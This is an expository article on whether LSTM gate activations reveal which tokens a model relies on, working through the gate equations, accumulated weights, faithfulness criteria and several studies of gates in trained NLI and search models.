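# Do LSTM gate activations show which tokens a model relies on?

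## LSTM gates and the claim that they mark important tokens

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a kind of recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory from step to step. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in the 1990s, and it became the usual choice for neural models of text. At every step, an LSTM computes three gates, which are vectors of values between 0 and 1 that control what enters the memory, what stays in it and what is output from it. Because these values differ from word to word, some researchers have used them as a record of which words matter to the network. Wang and Jiang (2015), in *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM*, plotted the gates of a trained network as heat maps and concluded that the network distinguished important word matches from unimportant ones. How far that conclusion holds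 depends on what a gate does in the computation and on what "important" means, which researchers have defined in at least three ways.

### Tokens, embeddings and recurrence

Before a network can process text, a program splits the text into tokens. In current language models, a token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*), but in most of the LSTM studies it is a word. Each token then gets an embedding, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers, with similar vectors for words that have similar uses.

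The simplest recurrent network keeps a single vector, the hidden state $h_t$, and updates it at each token:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ are learned in training, and tanh maps each entry to a value between -1 and 1. The same weights apply at every step, so the network can process a sentence of any length.

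This design fails when related words are far apart. Ghojogh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, give the example of a speaker who mentions being born in France and, several sentences later, explains that this is why they speak French. Learning that link requires sending an error signal back through every step in between, and each step multiplies the signal by another derivative. Over many steps, factors a little below one shrink the signal to almost nothing (the vanishing gradient problem), and factors a little above one make it explode. Hanada puts the memory of a simple recurrent network at about ten steps and that of a well-trained LSTM at several hundred.

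### The LSTM step by step

An LSTM carries two vectors forward instead of one: the cell state $c_t$, which is the memory proper, and the hidden state $h_t$, which is the output at each step. Six equations define a step. Apart from the choice of letters and the order of the terms, they are the ones in Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, and in Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*:

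$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(b_c + W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1}) \quad \text{(candidate)}$$

$$i_t = \sigma(b_i + W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1}) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$

$$f_t = \sigma(b_f + W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1}) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \quad \text{(cell state)}$$

$$o_t = \sigma(b_o + W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1}) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \quad \text{(hidden state)}$$

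Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The candidate is the new content from the current token that could be added to the memory. It is the only one of the four learned vectors that can have negative entries. The gates only scale other vectors.

An input gate value near 0 keeps that entry of the candidate out of memory, and a value near 1 writes it in full. Despite its name, the forget gate *keeps* the old memory when its value is near 1 and erases it when its value is near 0. An output gate value near 0 makes that entry of the hidden state close to 0 whatever the memory holds, and a value near 1 passes the memory through with only the tanh squashing. For example, if an entry has an old memory of 0.8 and a candidate of -0.5, a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.1 give a new memory of 0.72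 - 0.05 = 0.67, which is close to the old value. Swapping the two gate values gives 0.08 - 0.45 = -0.37, which comes mostly from the new token. An output gate of 0.5 would then halve the tanh of the new memory.

The gates act separately on each entry of the cell state, so one entry can hold its value across a whole sentence while another changes at every word. The forget gate also eases the vanishing gradient problem. The direct derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $c_{t-1}$ is the forget gate, so a value near 1 passes the error signal back almost undiminished. Each gate depends on the previous hidden state as well as the current token, so the same word can get different gate values in different sentences.

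Arras and colleagues, including Hochreiter, write that LSTM gates were originally intended to control the flow of information without being information themselves. This design does not make the gates measures of importance.

Two relatives of this network turn up repeatedly in the literature. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state and no output gate. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write its update as

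$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

where $\tilde{h}_t$ is the GRU's candidate and $z_t$ is its update gate. (A further gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate.) One number therefore does the work of two: a GRU can write more of a new token only by erasing more of what came before. In an LSTM the input and forget gates are free to move independently, so a large input gate implies nothing about how much old memory survives.

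A bidirectional LSTM runs one LSTM over the sentence from left to right and another from right to left, then concatenates their hidden states at each token. It needs the whole sentence in advance. Each token has two input gates, two forget gates and two output gates, and the gate activations can differ between the two directions.

Transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence, replaced LSTMs in language modelling after 2017, and Hanada's notes cover the LSTM as the step before them. Newer designs such as xLSTM and Mamba still use gated recurrence, and some language models alternate Mamba layers with attention layers.

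### Natural language inference, the usual test bed

Most work on gate size uses natural language inference, a task in which the model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they are related. The label is *entailment* if the premise implies that the hypothesis is true, *contradiction* if it implies that the hypothesis is false, and *neutral* if it implies neither.

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs, was the first dataset large enough to train neural networks well on this task. To build it, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked them to write one caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through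 a field", the instructions suggested animals outdoors (entailment), puppies running to catch a stick (neutral) and pets sitting on a couch (contradiction). When five annotators labelled the same pair, all five agreed in 58% of cases and at least three agreed in 98%.

Photo captions are short and concrete, and they seldom contain words about time, belief or possibility. To fill that gap, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI, a corpus of about 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone calls. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so the test data have a *matched* half from those genres and a *mismatched* half from the other five. MultiNLI is much harder than SNLI. ESIM, a strong LSTM-based model of the time, scored 86.7% on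 SNLI and about 72% on MultiNLI when Williams and colleagues trained it on each.

ESIM is also the network in which Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, examined gates. It runs a bidirectional LSTM over each sentence, aligns the two sentences by attention, and runs a second bidirectional LSTM over the aligned result. Their main example shows why the task appeals to people who study explanations. The premise is "A kid is playing in the garden". A hypothesis in which the kid is having fun in the garden follows from it. Add "with her family" and the pair becomes neutral; have the kid take a nap instead and it becomes a contradiction. A reader can point to the words that make the difference, and can then look at whether the gates are large there. (What a reader can point to is what *ought* to matter. A trained network may reach the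 right label by some other route.)

### From a gate vector to a claim about a token

A gate is a vector with one entry per dimension of memory. It has 150 entries in the network that Wang and Jiang plotted, and 50 or 300 in the two versions of ESIM that Ghaeini and colleagues trained. "The input gate is higher on *nap* than on *the*" has no definite meaning, because some entries will be higher and others lower. To rank tokens or give each one a single colour in a heat map, one must first reduce each vector to a single number, its gate size.

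The usual summaries are the mean of the entries and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. These can rank tokens differently. In a memory with four dimensions, a gate of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) has mean 0.6 and norm 1.2, while a gate of (1, 1, 0, 0) has a lower mean, 0.5, but a higher norm, about 1.41. Both summaries also count every dimension equally, including any with zero weight in the output layer.

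With gate size in hand, the claim that gates mark important tokens comes in three strengths.

The weakest claim is that gate size correlates with the type of word or the structure of the signal. Wang and Jiang report that prepositions, articles and other stop words tend to have lower input gate values than nouns and verbs. In speech, the corresponding claim would be that gates change at the boundaries between sounds. Checking such a claim requires only the gate values and labels for the tokens, not the network's predictions.

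A second claim is that gate sizes are useful as weights. Many models must turn a sentence into one vector of fixed length, and one way is to average the hidden states. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference*, weighted that average by gate size, on the analogy that people remember only the important parts of a sentence after reading it. The weights are useful if the weighted average gives more accurate predictions than a plain one, whatever the reason.

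The third and strongest claim is that gate size shows what a *particular* prediction depended on. Ghaeini and colleagues come closest to making it. In the neutral example about the kid and her family, they find that the gate signal and the gates' effect on the output are both strong at "with her family", and they take this focus to explain why the model chose neutral. Their argument therefore does not rest on gate size alone. Their gate plots cover three sentence pairs.

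Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. For example, a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative might have large input gates on every noun, including "film", which occurs in good and bad reviews alike. Gate size would then correlate with word type, and weighting words by gate size might even help by giving less weight to articles and prepositions. But the label for any given review would hardly depend on "film". Only the third claim is about which tokens a model relies on, and it needs evidence about the model's output.

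### Faithfulness and plausibility

The terms for judging that third claim come largely from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on how researchers evaluate explanations of language-processing models. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model works.

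Gate heat maps are especially prone to this confusion. If a network has larger gates on content words than on stop words, nearly every heat map of its gates will highlight the words a human reader would have picked, and will look right whether or not the prediction depended on them. Jacovi and Goldberg reject both human judgement and human-provided correct answers as tests of faithfulness, because these measure what the model should have done. They also say that any claim that a component of a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. The same would apply to gates, even though gates take part in the computation.

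They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be some input where the explanation doesn't match the model. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. For example, a method might be faithful when a model classifies the sentiment of film reviews but not when it answers questions.

### Saliency, leave-one-out and attention weights

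To test gate size for faithfulness, researchers compare it with other measures of a token's importance, and three of these recur.

Saliency measures how much a model's output score would change if some input or internal value changed very slightly, and is calculated as the size of the derivative of the score with respect to that value. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied it to word embeddings and found that an LSTM sentiment classifier's saliency for "I hate the movie" was concentrated on "hate". They also found that saliency was misleading for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". A simple recurrent network had high saliency only on the second clause, yet it correctly labelled the sentence very negative, which it could not have done without using the first.

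Leave-one-out makes a larger change by removing or blanking a token, then running the model again and measuring how far the output moves. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, score a word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word is removed. The score is negative if the model does better without the word, as it did when "revelatory" was removed from the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compare the model's output before and after the removal without using the correct label. This version fits Jacovi and Goldberg's rules better.

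An attention weight is a learned number that sets how much one position counts in a weighted average of hidden states. In the models that Jain and Wallace study, a scoring function compares each hidden state with a query vector, such as a representation of the hypothesis, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Attention thus gives each token a single weight, whereas an LSTM, as Levy and colleagues point out, weights every dimension of its memory separately. Attention weights, like gate sizes, can be read as marking important tokens, but whether that reading is justified has been openly disputed since Jain and Wallace's paper.

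## What the equations say about gate size and a token's contribution

Attention puts an explicit weight on every token. An LSTM contains no such list of weights, but its memory update implies one. To find it, take a sentence of three tokens and a cell state that starts at zero. The first token leaves $i_1 \odot \tilde{c}_1$ in memory. The second step scales that by $f_2$ and adds $i_2 \odot \tilde{c}_2$. The third step scales everything so far by $f_3$ and adds a term of its own:

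$$c_3 = f_3 \odot f_2 \odot i_1 \odot \tilde{c}_1 + f_3 \odot i_2 \odot \tilde{c}_2 + i_3 \odot \tilde{c}_3$$

For a sentence of $T$ tokens, the same substitution gives

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \Big( i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k \Big) \odot \tilde{c}_j$$

Levy and colleagues base their account of the LSTM on this sum. It also appears in Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer's *Recurrent Additive Networks* (2017), an earlier paper by three of the same people. Murdoch and Szlam base a method for scoring words on it in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (2017).

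The bracketed term is the token's accumulated weight, which is its input gate multiplied by every later forget gate. Multiplying the accumulated weight by the candidate gives the token's contribution. The accumulated weight and the contribution are both vectors with one entry per dimension of memory. In each dimension, the tokens' contributions add up to exactly what is in memory when the sentence ends. This holds for every LSTM with the standard equations, trained or not.

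### An example with one memory entry

Suppose the memory has a single entry and the network reads three tokens. The forget gate is 0.95 at the second step and 0.9 at the third.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of the input gates' total | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Later forget gates | 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.9 | none |
| Accumulated weight | 0.342 | 0.810 | 0.500 |
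| Candidate | 0.9 | 0.05 | -0.6 |
| Contribution | 0.308 | 0.041 | -0.300 |

A heat map of the input gates would give token 2 half of the total, but token 2 contributes the least of the three because its gate is wide open to a candidate close to zero. The order by input gate (2, 3, 1) is the exact reverse of the order by size of contribution (1, 3, 2). Including the forget gates doesn't help here, since the accumulated weights rank the tokens in the same order as the input gates.

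The final memory is 0.048, because the contributions of tokens 1 and 3 nearly cancel. That value is close to zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the sentence had little effect on this entry. Without token 3's term the memory would be 0.348, and without token 1's it would be -0.260. Without token 2's it would be 0.008, which is hardly a change. (This removes terms from the sum and leaves everything else fixed. Deleting a token from the sentence would also change the later gates and candidates.)

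These numbers are invented, and a trained network might never produce similar ones. If candidates tended to be large wherever input gates were large, gate size would rank tokens fairly well. The equations don't require that, so it has to be tested by measuring a particular network.

The equations do guarantee something weaker, an upper bound on each token's contribution. Every forget gate is at most 1 and every candidate lies between -1 and 1, so in each dimension the size of a token's contribution can't exceed its input gate. A gate near 0 therefore rules out a large contribution to that entry of the final memory, while a gate near 1 allows one but doesn't imply it. This makes input gate size informative mainly when it is low. If two tokens have gates of 0.4 and 0.9, the gates alone don't show which token contributed more.

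### What the input gate leaves out

The candidate supplies the size and sign of what enters memory. In a classifier of film reviews, "wonderful" and "dreadful" could both have an input gate of 0.8 in some entry, with candidates of 0.9 and -0.9. The two words would then have opposite effects despite having the same gate size, so a heat map of gates cannot distinguish evidence for the predicted label from evidence against it.

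A token's input gate is computed before the network reads the rest of the sentence, and later forget gates can erase what it let in. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018) calculate how quickly this happens in a reduced LSTM that has only a forget gate. With a common initialisation, that gate starts training at about 0.73, and ten steps at that value leave about 4% of the original content. With a different initialisation, suited to images read pixel by pixel, the gate entries with the longest memory start at 0.9987 and keep about 97% over twenty steps.

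If an ordinary LSTM had those two rates, an input gate of 0.9 ten steps before the end could correspond to an accumulated weight of 0.04 in one entry and 0.89 in another. In practice, Murdoch and Szlam found that word scores often gave false positives when they ignored the later forget gates.

**The output gate and the readout weights.** A typical classifier computes the score of each label $a$ from the last hidden state:

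$$s_a = w_a \cdot \big( o_T \odot \tanh(c_T) \big)$$

where $w_a$ is a vector of readout weights for that label. If the output gate is near 0 in some dimension, a large contribution there has no direct effect on the score. The same is true if every label has the same readout weight in that dimension, because adding an equal amount to all the scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The tanh is a further complication. It flattens large values, so the effect of one contribution on the score depends on how large the others are.

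All of these factors are visible in a network that Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues analyzed in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). The network has two layers of 650 units each and learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. They studied how it gets the verb right in sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy", where the noun just before the verb differs in number from the subject. They set each unit to zero in turn, and two units, both in the second layer, stood out. Zeroing one of them cut accuracy from 92% to 48% on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun in between. Zeroing the other cut it from 87% to 54% when the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural.

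In rough outline, the unit for singular subjects opens its input gate at a singular subject and adds a negative candidate to memory. The input gate then closes, though not quite completely at the next word, and the forget gate stays near 1, which protects the stored value from the second noun. The output gate opens just before the verb. The unit's readout weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so the negative memory raises their scores. Interpreting the stored value therefore requires knowing the sign of the readout weight.

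This example also supports reading gates, since the unit's input gate is high on the word that determines the verb. But the reader has to know which unit to look at. With 650 units in the layer, opening one input gate from 0 to 1 raises the mean gate size by about 0.0015, which is too small to see on a heat map. The rest of the mean comes from units that may have nothing to do with the choice between "greets" and "greet".

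A token can also change a prediction through the hidden state, even if it leaves nothing in the final cell state. Suppose that in "not good", "not" writes a value to one entry of the cell state, the output gate passes it into the hidden state, and the forget gate erases it from the cell state at "good". The contribution of "not" to the final cell state is then close to zero. But the network has used that hidden state to compute the gates and the candidate for "good", and this may have changed the candidate from 0.7 to -0.7. That whole difference appears in the term for "good" in the unrolled sum.

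Lee and colleagues point out that an LSTM's cell state is a weighted sum of candidates rather than input vectors, because each candidate depends on earlier tokens as well as its own. The gates depend on earlier tokens too. *The RNN Homunculus* (Fan, Manolache and van Gemert, 2026) describes them as a second recurrent network inside the first, one that has to learn useful gate values through the same recurrent computation that the gates are supposed to make trainable. In the language model of Lakretz and colleagues, one unit that tracks sentence structure has strong connections to the units that store the subject's number. A word that changes the first unit can therefore change how long the others keep information from a different word.

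A token's contribution includes much more than the input gate, but it still covers only the token's direct path into memory. It measures the token's part of the sum exactly, without capturing all of the token's influence.

### What forget and output gates could indicate

The input gate at least corresponds to the token being read, but at best it indicates what fraction of the candidate update the network added to its cell state at that step.

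The forget gate at step $t$ scales the memory of earlier tokens and does not appear in token $t$'s own accumulated weight. Lowering the forget gate at step 3 of the example from 0.9 to 0.1 would cut the contributions of tokens 1 and 2 to 0.034 and 0.005 and leave token 3's at -0.300. A low forget gate is therefore a sign that the model is discarding old content. It may do so because the new token is important (a new subject, say, or the start of a new clause) or because the old content is no longer needed. At the first token the forget gate has no effect, since it multiplies a memory of zero, but a heat map still gives it a colour.

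A high forget gate may, if anything, mark the tokens that don't matter. Fan and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of 100 tokens in which two tokens determined the label and the rest were filler. In an LSTM run that learned the task, the forget gate rose on the filler tokens, where the network has to retain earlier information. They caution that this average alone does not show that the memory survives, because the input gate and the candidate also change the cell state and the output gate affects the hidden state. So they also measured how far the hidden state moved at each token. It moved less at filler tokens than at informative ones, which is better evidence than the gate alone.

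Most of the memory that the output gate scales usually comes from earlier tokens. In Lakretz and colleagues' network, the output gate opens at the word before the verb, which is "cars" in "the boy near the cars greets", but the grammatical number it lets through came from "boy". If a classifier uses only the last hidden state, only the last output gate scales its input directly, and the earlier ones matter through their effect on later gates and candidates. If a classifier averages all the hidden states, every output gate scales part of its input directly, but that part still mixes information from several tokens.

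GRU gate sizes are easier to misread in one respect, because a token's accumulated weight is its update gate multiplied by one minus each later update gate. If the three input gates in the example were GRU update gates, the accumulated weights would be 0.02, 0.45 and 0.50. Token 3 would have the largest weight although token 2 has the largest gate, and token 1 would have almost none because the large gate at token 2 erased most of its contribution.

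### Retraining an LSTM with parts removed

Gates may still be important to the network. Levy and colleagues tested how much of an LSTM's performance depends on them by training simplified versions. The first replaces the standard candidate, which is the output of a simple recurrent network, with a linear function of the current token alone, $\tilde{c}_t = W_c x_t$. The second also drops the output gate. The third keeps the linear candidate and computes every gate from the current token alone, so the only recurrence left is the memory update. Finally, they removed the gates, which turns the LSTM back into a simple recurrent network.

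They tested these on four tasks: predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank (a standard collection of about a million words), answering questions about a passage, finding the grammatical dependencies in a sentence, and translating English into German. They kept settings that other researchers had tuned for the full LSTM, except for a lower learning rate in the gateless translation model, which would not train otherwise. Using settings tuned for the full LSTM puts the simplified versions at a disadvantage.

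| Task and measure | Full LSTM | Linear candidate | Linear candidate, no output gate | Linear candidate, gates see current token only | No gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, medium model (perplexity, lower is better) | 83.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 140.9 |
| Penn Treebank, large model (perplexity) | 78.8 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 82.9 | 126.1 |
| Question answering, BiDAF system (F1) | 77.5 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
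| Question answering, DrQA system (F1) | 78.2 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 66.5 |
| Parsing (labelled attachment score) | 88.05 | 88.49 | 88.31 | 87.96 | 84.61 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 38.19 | 37.84 | 38.36 | 36.98 | 26.52 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. Making the candidate linear lowers perplexity on the Penn Treebank and worsens results on the other tasks by at most a point. Removing the gates worsens results far more, especially in language modelling and translation. Levy and colleagues conclude that the weighted sum accounts for most of an LSTM's performance, and that the recurrent network inside the candidate adds little. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that, on the same medium-sized benchmark, their network with a linear candidate and no output gate reached a perplexity of 81.9, against 82.7 for an LSTM.

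The experiment doesn't show that gates indicate which tokens matter, even if gates account for most of the network's performance. The version without gates also lacks the additive memory, so the gap between 83.9 and 140.9 measures the loss of the whole mechanism, which depends on the product of gates and content. Perplexity is also an average over a test set, so it can establish that a kind of network needs gates, but not which word had the most influence on a given prediction.

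The version whose gates see only the current token is more awkward still for the reading of gates as importance. In the first layer of such a network, a word has the same gate values wherever it occurs. The input gate for "film" is the same in a review where the word is irrelevant and in one where everything turns on it. First-layer gate size is then a fixed property of the vocabulary, like word frequency, and yet the medium language model and the parser do about as well as with ordinary gates. (Accumulated weights still vary from sentence to sentence, because different words follow. Gates in higher layers also vary, since their inputs already contain context.)

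Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, later simplified the LSTM in a similar way and reported results competitive with Mamba and transformers on several tasks. They also found that gates without context have a limit. On a task that requires memorising some tokens and filtering out others, their minimal LSTM was 38% accurate with one layer and 96% accurate with three.

Other experiments remove gates. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, fixed each gate at 1 in turn and trained the resulting networks on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales, with 200 random settings for each combination of gate and dataset. Removing the forget gate worsened performance on all three datasets. Removing the input gate worsened it on speech and handwriting but made no significant difference on the chorales, and Greff and colleagues expected language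 modelling to behave like music. When the input gate is always 1, every token has the same input gate value, so any difference in their contributions must come from the candidates and the forget gates. A network can evidently learn to work that way. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby kept only the forget gate and scaled new content by one minus its value. Their network scored 92.5% on a benchmark of scrambled handwritten digits, against 91% for the standard LSTM.

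Performance measures also cannot show that gate size reflects a token's contribution, because two networks can compute almost the same function with different gates. Suppose an LSTM has a linear candidate and a memory entry whose input gates are all small. Lowering that entry's gate bias by the logarithm of 2 roughly halves its gates, and doubling its candidate weights restores the products. The memory, and therefore the predictions, hardly change, but the ranking of tokens by mean gate size can. For example, in a memory with two entries, suppose token A has input gates (0.10, 0.02) and token B has (0.02, 0.08). A has the higher mean, 0.06 against 0.05. Halving the first entry's gates and doubling its candidates puts B ahead, at about 0.045 against 0.035, although the contributions are nearly the same as before.

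### Accumulated weights compared with attention

If input gates alone are a poor guide to a token's contribution, accumulated weights seem closer to an LSTM's counterpart of attention. Levy and colleagues describe the two computations as related but list three differences in how each produces its weights.

An LSTM's accumulated weights are vectors, so one token can dominate some dimensions of the memory and be absent from others. A single attention weight per token does not allow this. Transformers are somewhere in between, because they run several attention heads side by side, each with its own weights for part of the representation. Reducing a token's accumulated weights to a single number requires a summary such as the L2 norm, which has the same problems as summaries of gate vectors.

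Accumulated weights also come from a running product, updated one step at a time. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with its square as in attention, which compares every pair of positions. But a product of forget gates can only shrink. Once the gates have reduced a token's weight in some dimension, no later gate can restore it, whereas attention can still give a distant token full weight. The LSTM therefore has a built-in bias towards nearby words, and an accumulated weight partly reflects a token's position.

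The third difference is normalisation. Attention weights sum to one, so more for one token means less for another. An LSTM's accumulated weights can sum to anything up to the number of tokens, and in the three-token example they sum to 1.652. Feng and colleagues point out that with all gates near 1, the memory approaches a plain sum of the candidates and can keep growing as the text gets longer. Dividing gate sizes by their total, as in the second row of the example, makes them sum to one, but in the LSTM itself more weight for one token still need not mean less for another. A GRU's accumulated weights do sum to one in each dimension, counting the weight that remains on the initial state, so it computes a true weighted average.

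Levy and colleagues also drew heat maps of the L2 norms of these weights for four sentences, using the simplified LSTM. The current word always had the largest weight, as expected of weights that only shrink. Otherwise, the pattern depended on the task. The language model soon dropped common function words but kept rare words that signalled the topic. The parser was more likely to keep function words when they were useful for syntax, and tended to keep the head of a phrase until the phrase ended. These patterns make sense for both tasks and support using accumulated weights over raw gates, because accumulated weights include how long the network kept a word. However, the heat maps cover only four sentences, and the weights include neither the candidates nor the readout.

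Lee and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a similar picture. For each position, they find the earlier word whose accumulated weight has the largest single entry, and describe it as the word with the strongest influence on the next prediction. But the equations show only that one dimension of memory has kept this word better than any dimension has kept another word. That dimension might hold a value near zero or have no effect on the next prediction.

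Attention has the same gap between weight and contribution, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They examined BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. Its attention output is a sum of weights times transformed input vectors, so a token with a large weight and a tiny vector adds very little. The separator token that BERT places between passages receives remarkably large attention weights, but its vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest (a rank correlation of -0.69), and it contributes little. Among ordinary words, frequent ones had shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), while attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency (0.06).

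*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) shows that Mamba has a similar expansion. In a copying task in *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025), scores that include the content identify the relevant tokens better than the weights alone. An LSTM's candidates have a narrower range than BERT's vectors, since no entry can exceed 1 in size, but they can still be close to zero at the tokens where the gates are open.

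## Gate values observed in trained networks

The equations allow a large input gate to accompany a small contribution, but training might still produce networks whose gates open mainly at the words that matter. Several groups have examined the gates of trained networks, either by plotting them for a few inputs or by averaging them over many. The gates do not behave the same way in all of these networks, whose tasks range from labelling sentence pairs to synthesising speech.

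### Stop words, content words and "not"

The averages most directly relevant to word importance come from Wang and Jiang, whose match-LSTM labels SNLI pairs in two stages. First, one LSTM reads the premise and another reads the hypothesis. Then a third LSTM goes through the hypothesis word by word. At each word, its input joins the hypothesis LSTM's hidden state with an attention-weighted average of the premise's hidden states, which gives the most weight to the best-matching premise words. A classifier predicts the label from the third LSTM's last hidden state. The version whose gates Wang and Jiang plotted was 85.7% accurate on the test set.

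The gates they studied belong to the third LSTM, so they scale the result of a comparison rather than a word. The input gate at "cat" controls how much of the match between "cat" and, say, "dog" enters memory. Both halves of the input are hidden states, so they also contain information about earlier words. (A larger variant that used word embeddings directly was nearly as accurate, at 85.3%, and its gates would have been easier to attribute to single words.)

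Wang and Jiang first plotted the gates for three hypotheses paired with one premise, "A dog jumping for a Frisbee in the snow". They then computed averages to check what they saw.

| Gate and group | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate, stop words | 0.287 | 0.084 |
| Input gate, content words | 0.347 | 0.116 |
| Input gate, "not" | 0.444 | 0.104 |
| Forget gate, entailment pairs | 0.446 | 0.123 |
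| Forget gate, neutral pairs | 0.507 | 0.148 |
| Forget gate, contradiction pairs | 0.536 | 0.170 |

Content words have larger input gates than stop words on average, but the difference of 0.06 is smaller than either standard deviation. If the standard deviations describe variation between tokens, and the values are roughly normally distributed, a random content word has a larger gate than a random stop word only about two times in three. An average over thousands of tokens can therefore show a real difference between the classes and still be a poor guide to any one sentence, where a preposition will often have a larger gate than a noun.

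The mean gate value for "not", 0.444, is better evidence. It is well above the mean for content words even though "not" counts as a stop word, so the gates evidently do more than separate stop words from the rest. Wang and Jiang suggest that stop words get larger gates when they are critical for the classification. But the mean covers all uses of "not", and a network that opened its gates equally at every "not" would produce the same value. Showing that the gate follows importance would require comparing pairs in which "not" decides the label with pairs in which it makes no difference.

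### The account of remembered mismatches

Wang and Jiang interpret the forget gates more ambitiously. In their contradiction example, the hypothesis is "A cat washed his face and whiskers with his front paw", and the forget gates are high from the first "his" to the end. They believe the network has by then found two mismatches, cat with dog and washing with jumping, and retains them for the final prediction. In the entailment example, the forget gates are lower overall. They therefore hypothesise that the network keeps important mismatches and forgets good matches, and that it predicts entailment by default if no mismatch is in memory at the end.

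The averages in the table fit this account, since forget gates are lowest for entailment. But Wang and Jiang proposed it after seeing the gates, and the same averages fit other accounts. For example, the forget gate might rise whenever the current word has no counterpart in the premise, as with "whiskers" in the contradictory hypothesis and "owner" in the neutral one. Hypotheses that contradict the premise or go beyond it probably contain more such words, so their forget gates would be higher on average even if the memory held nothing about an earlier mismatch.

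The size of the averages is also a problem for this account. Eight words follow "washed", so if every forget gate had the contradiction average of 0.536, less than 1% of what the network stored at "washed" would remain at the end. The account can only be right if some memory entries have much higher forget gates than the average, and the average can't be used to tell which entries these are or whether they hold the mismatch. Changing "cat" to "dog" and checking whether the later forget gates fall would test the account, but Wang and Jiang report no such experiment. They drew no important conclusion about the output gates, noting only that these seemed to be larger than the input gates and to rise and fall with them.

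### A search model that nearly closed its gates on "paint"

Palangi, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Sentence Embedding Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, also concluded that input gates detect important words and attenuate unimportant ones. Their model ranks web pages. One LSTM turns the search query into a vector, another turns a page's title into a vector, and the cosine similarity of the two is the page's score. They trained the model on 200,000 pairs of a query and the title a user clicked, to score the clicked title higher than randomly chosen ones.

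The model was built without a forget gate, on the grounds that the length of each query or title is known in advance and the memory starts at zero each time. Nothing that enters this memory is scaled down later, so each word's candidate keeps a weight equal to its input gate. Input gate size should therefore indicate importance here if it does anywhere, although a word with a large input gate still adds little if its candidate is close to zero.

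In the first example, the query is "hotels in shanghai" and the title is "shanghai hotels accommodation hotel in shanghai discount and reservation". Most of the 32 input gates have very small values at "accommodation", "discount" and "reservation". That looks sensible, because the remaining words cover the query. In the second example, the query is "how to fix bath tub wont turn off" and the title begins "how do you paint a bathtub and what paint should you use". Most of the gates have very small values at "you", "and" and both occurrences of "paint".

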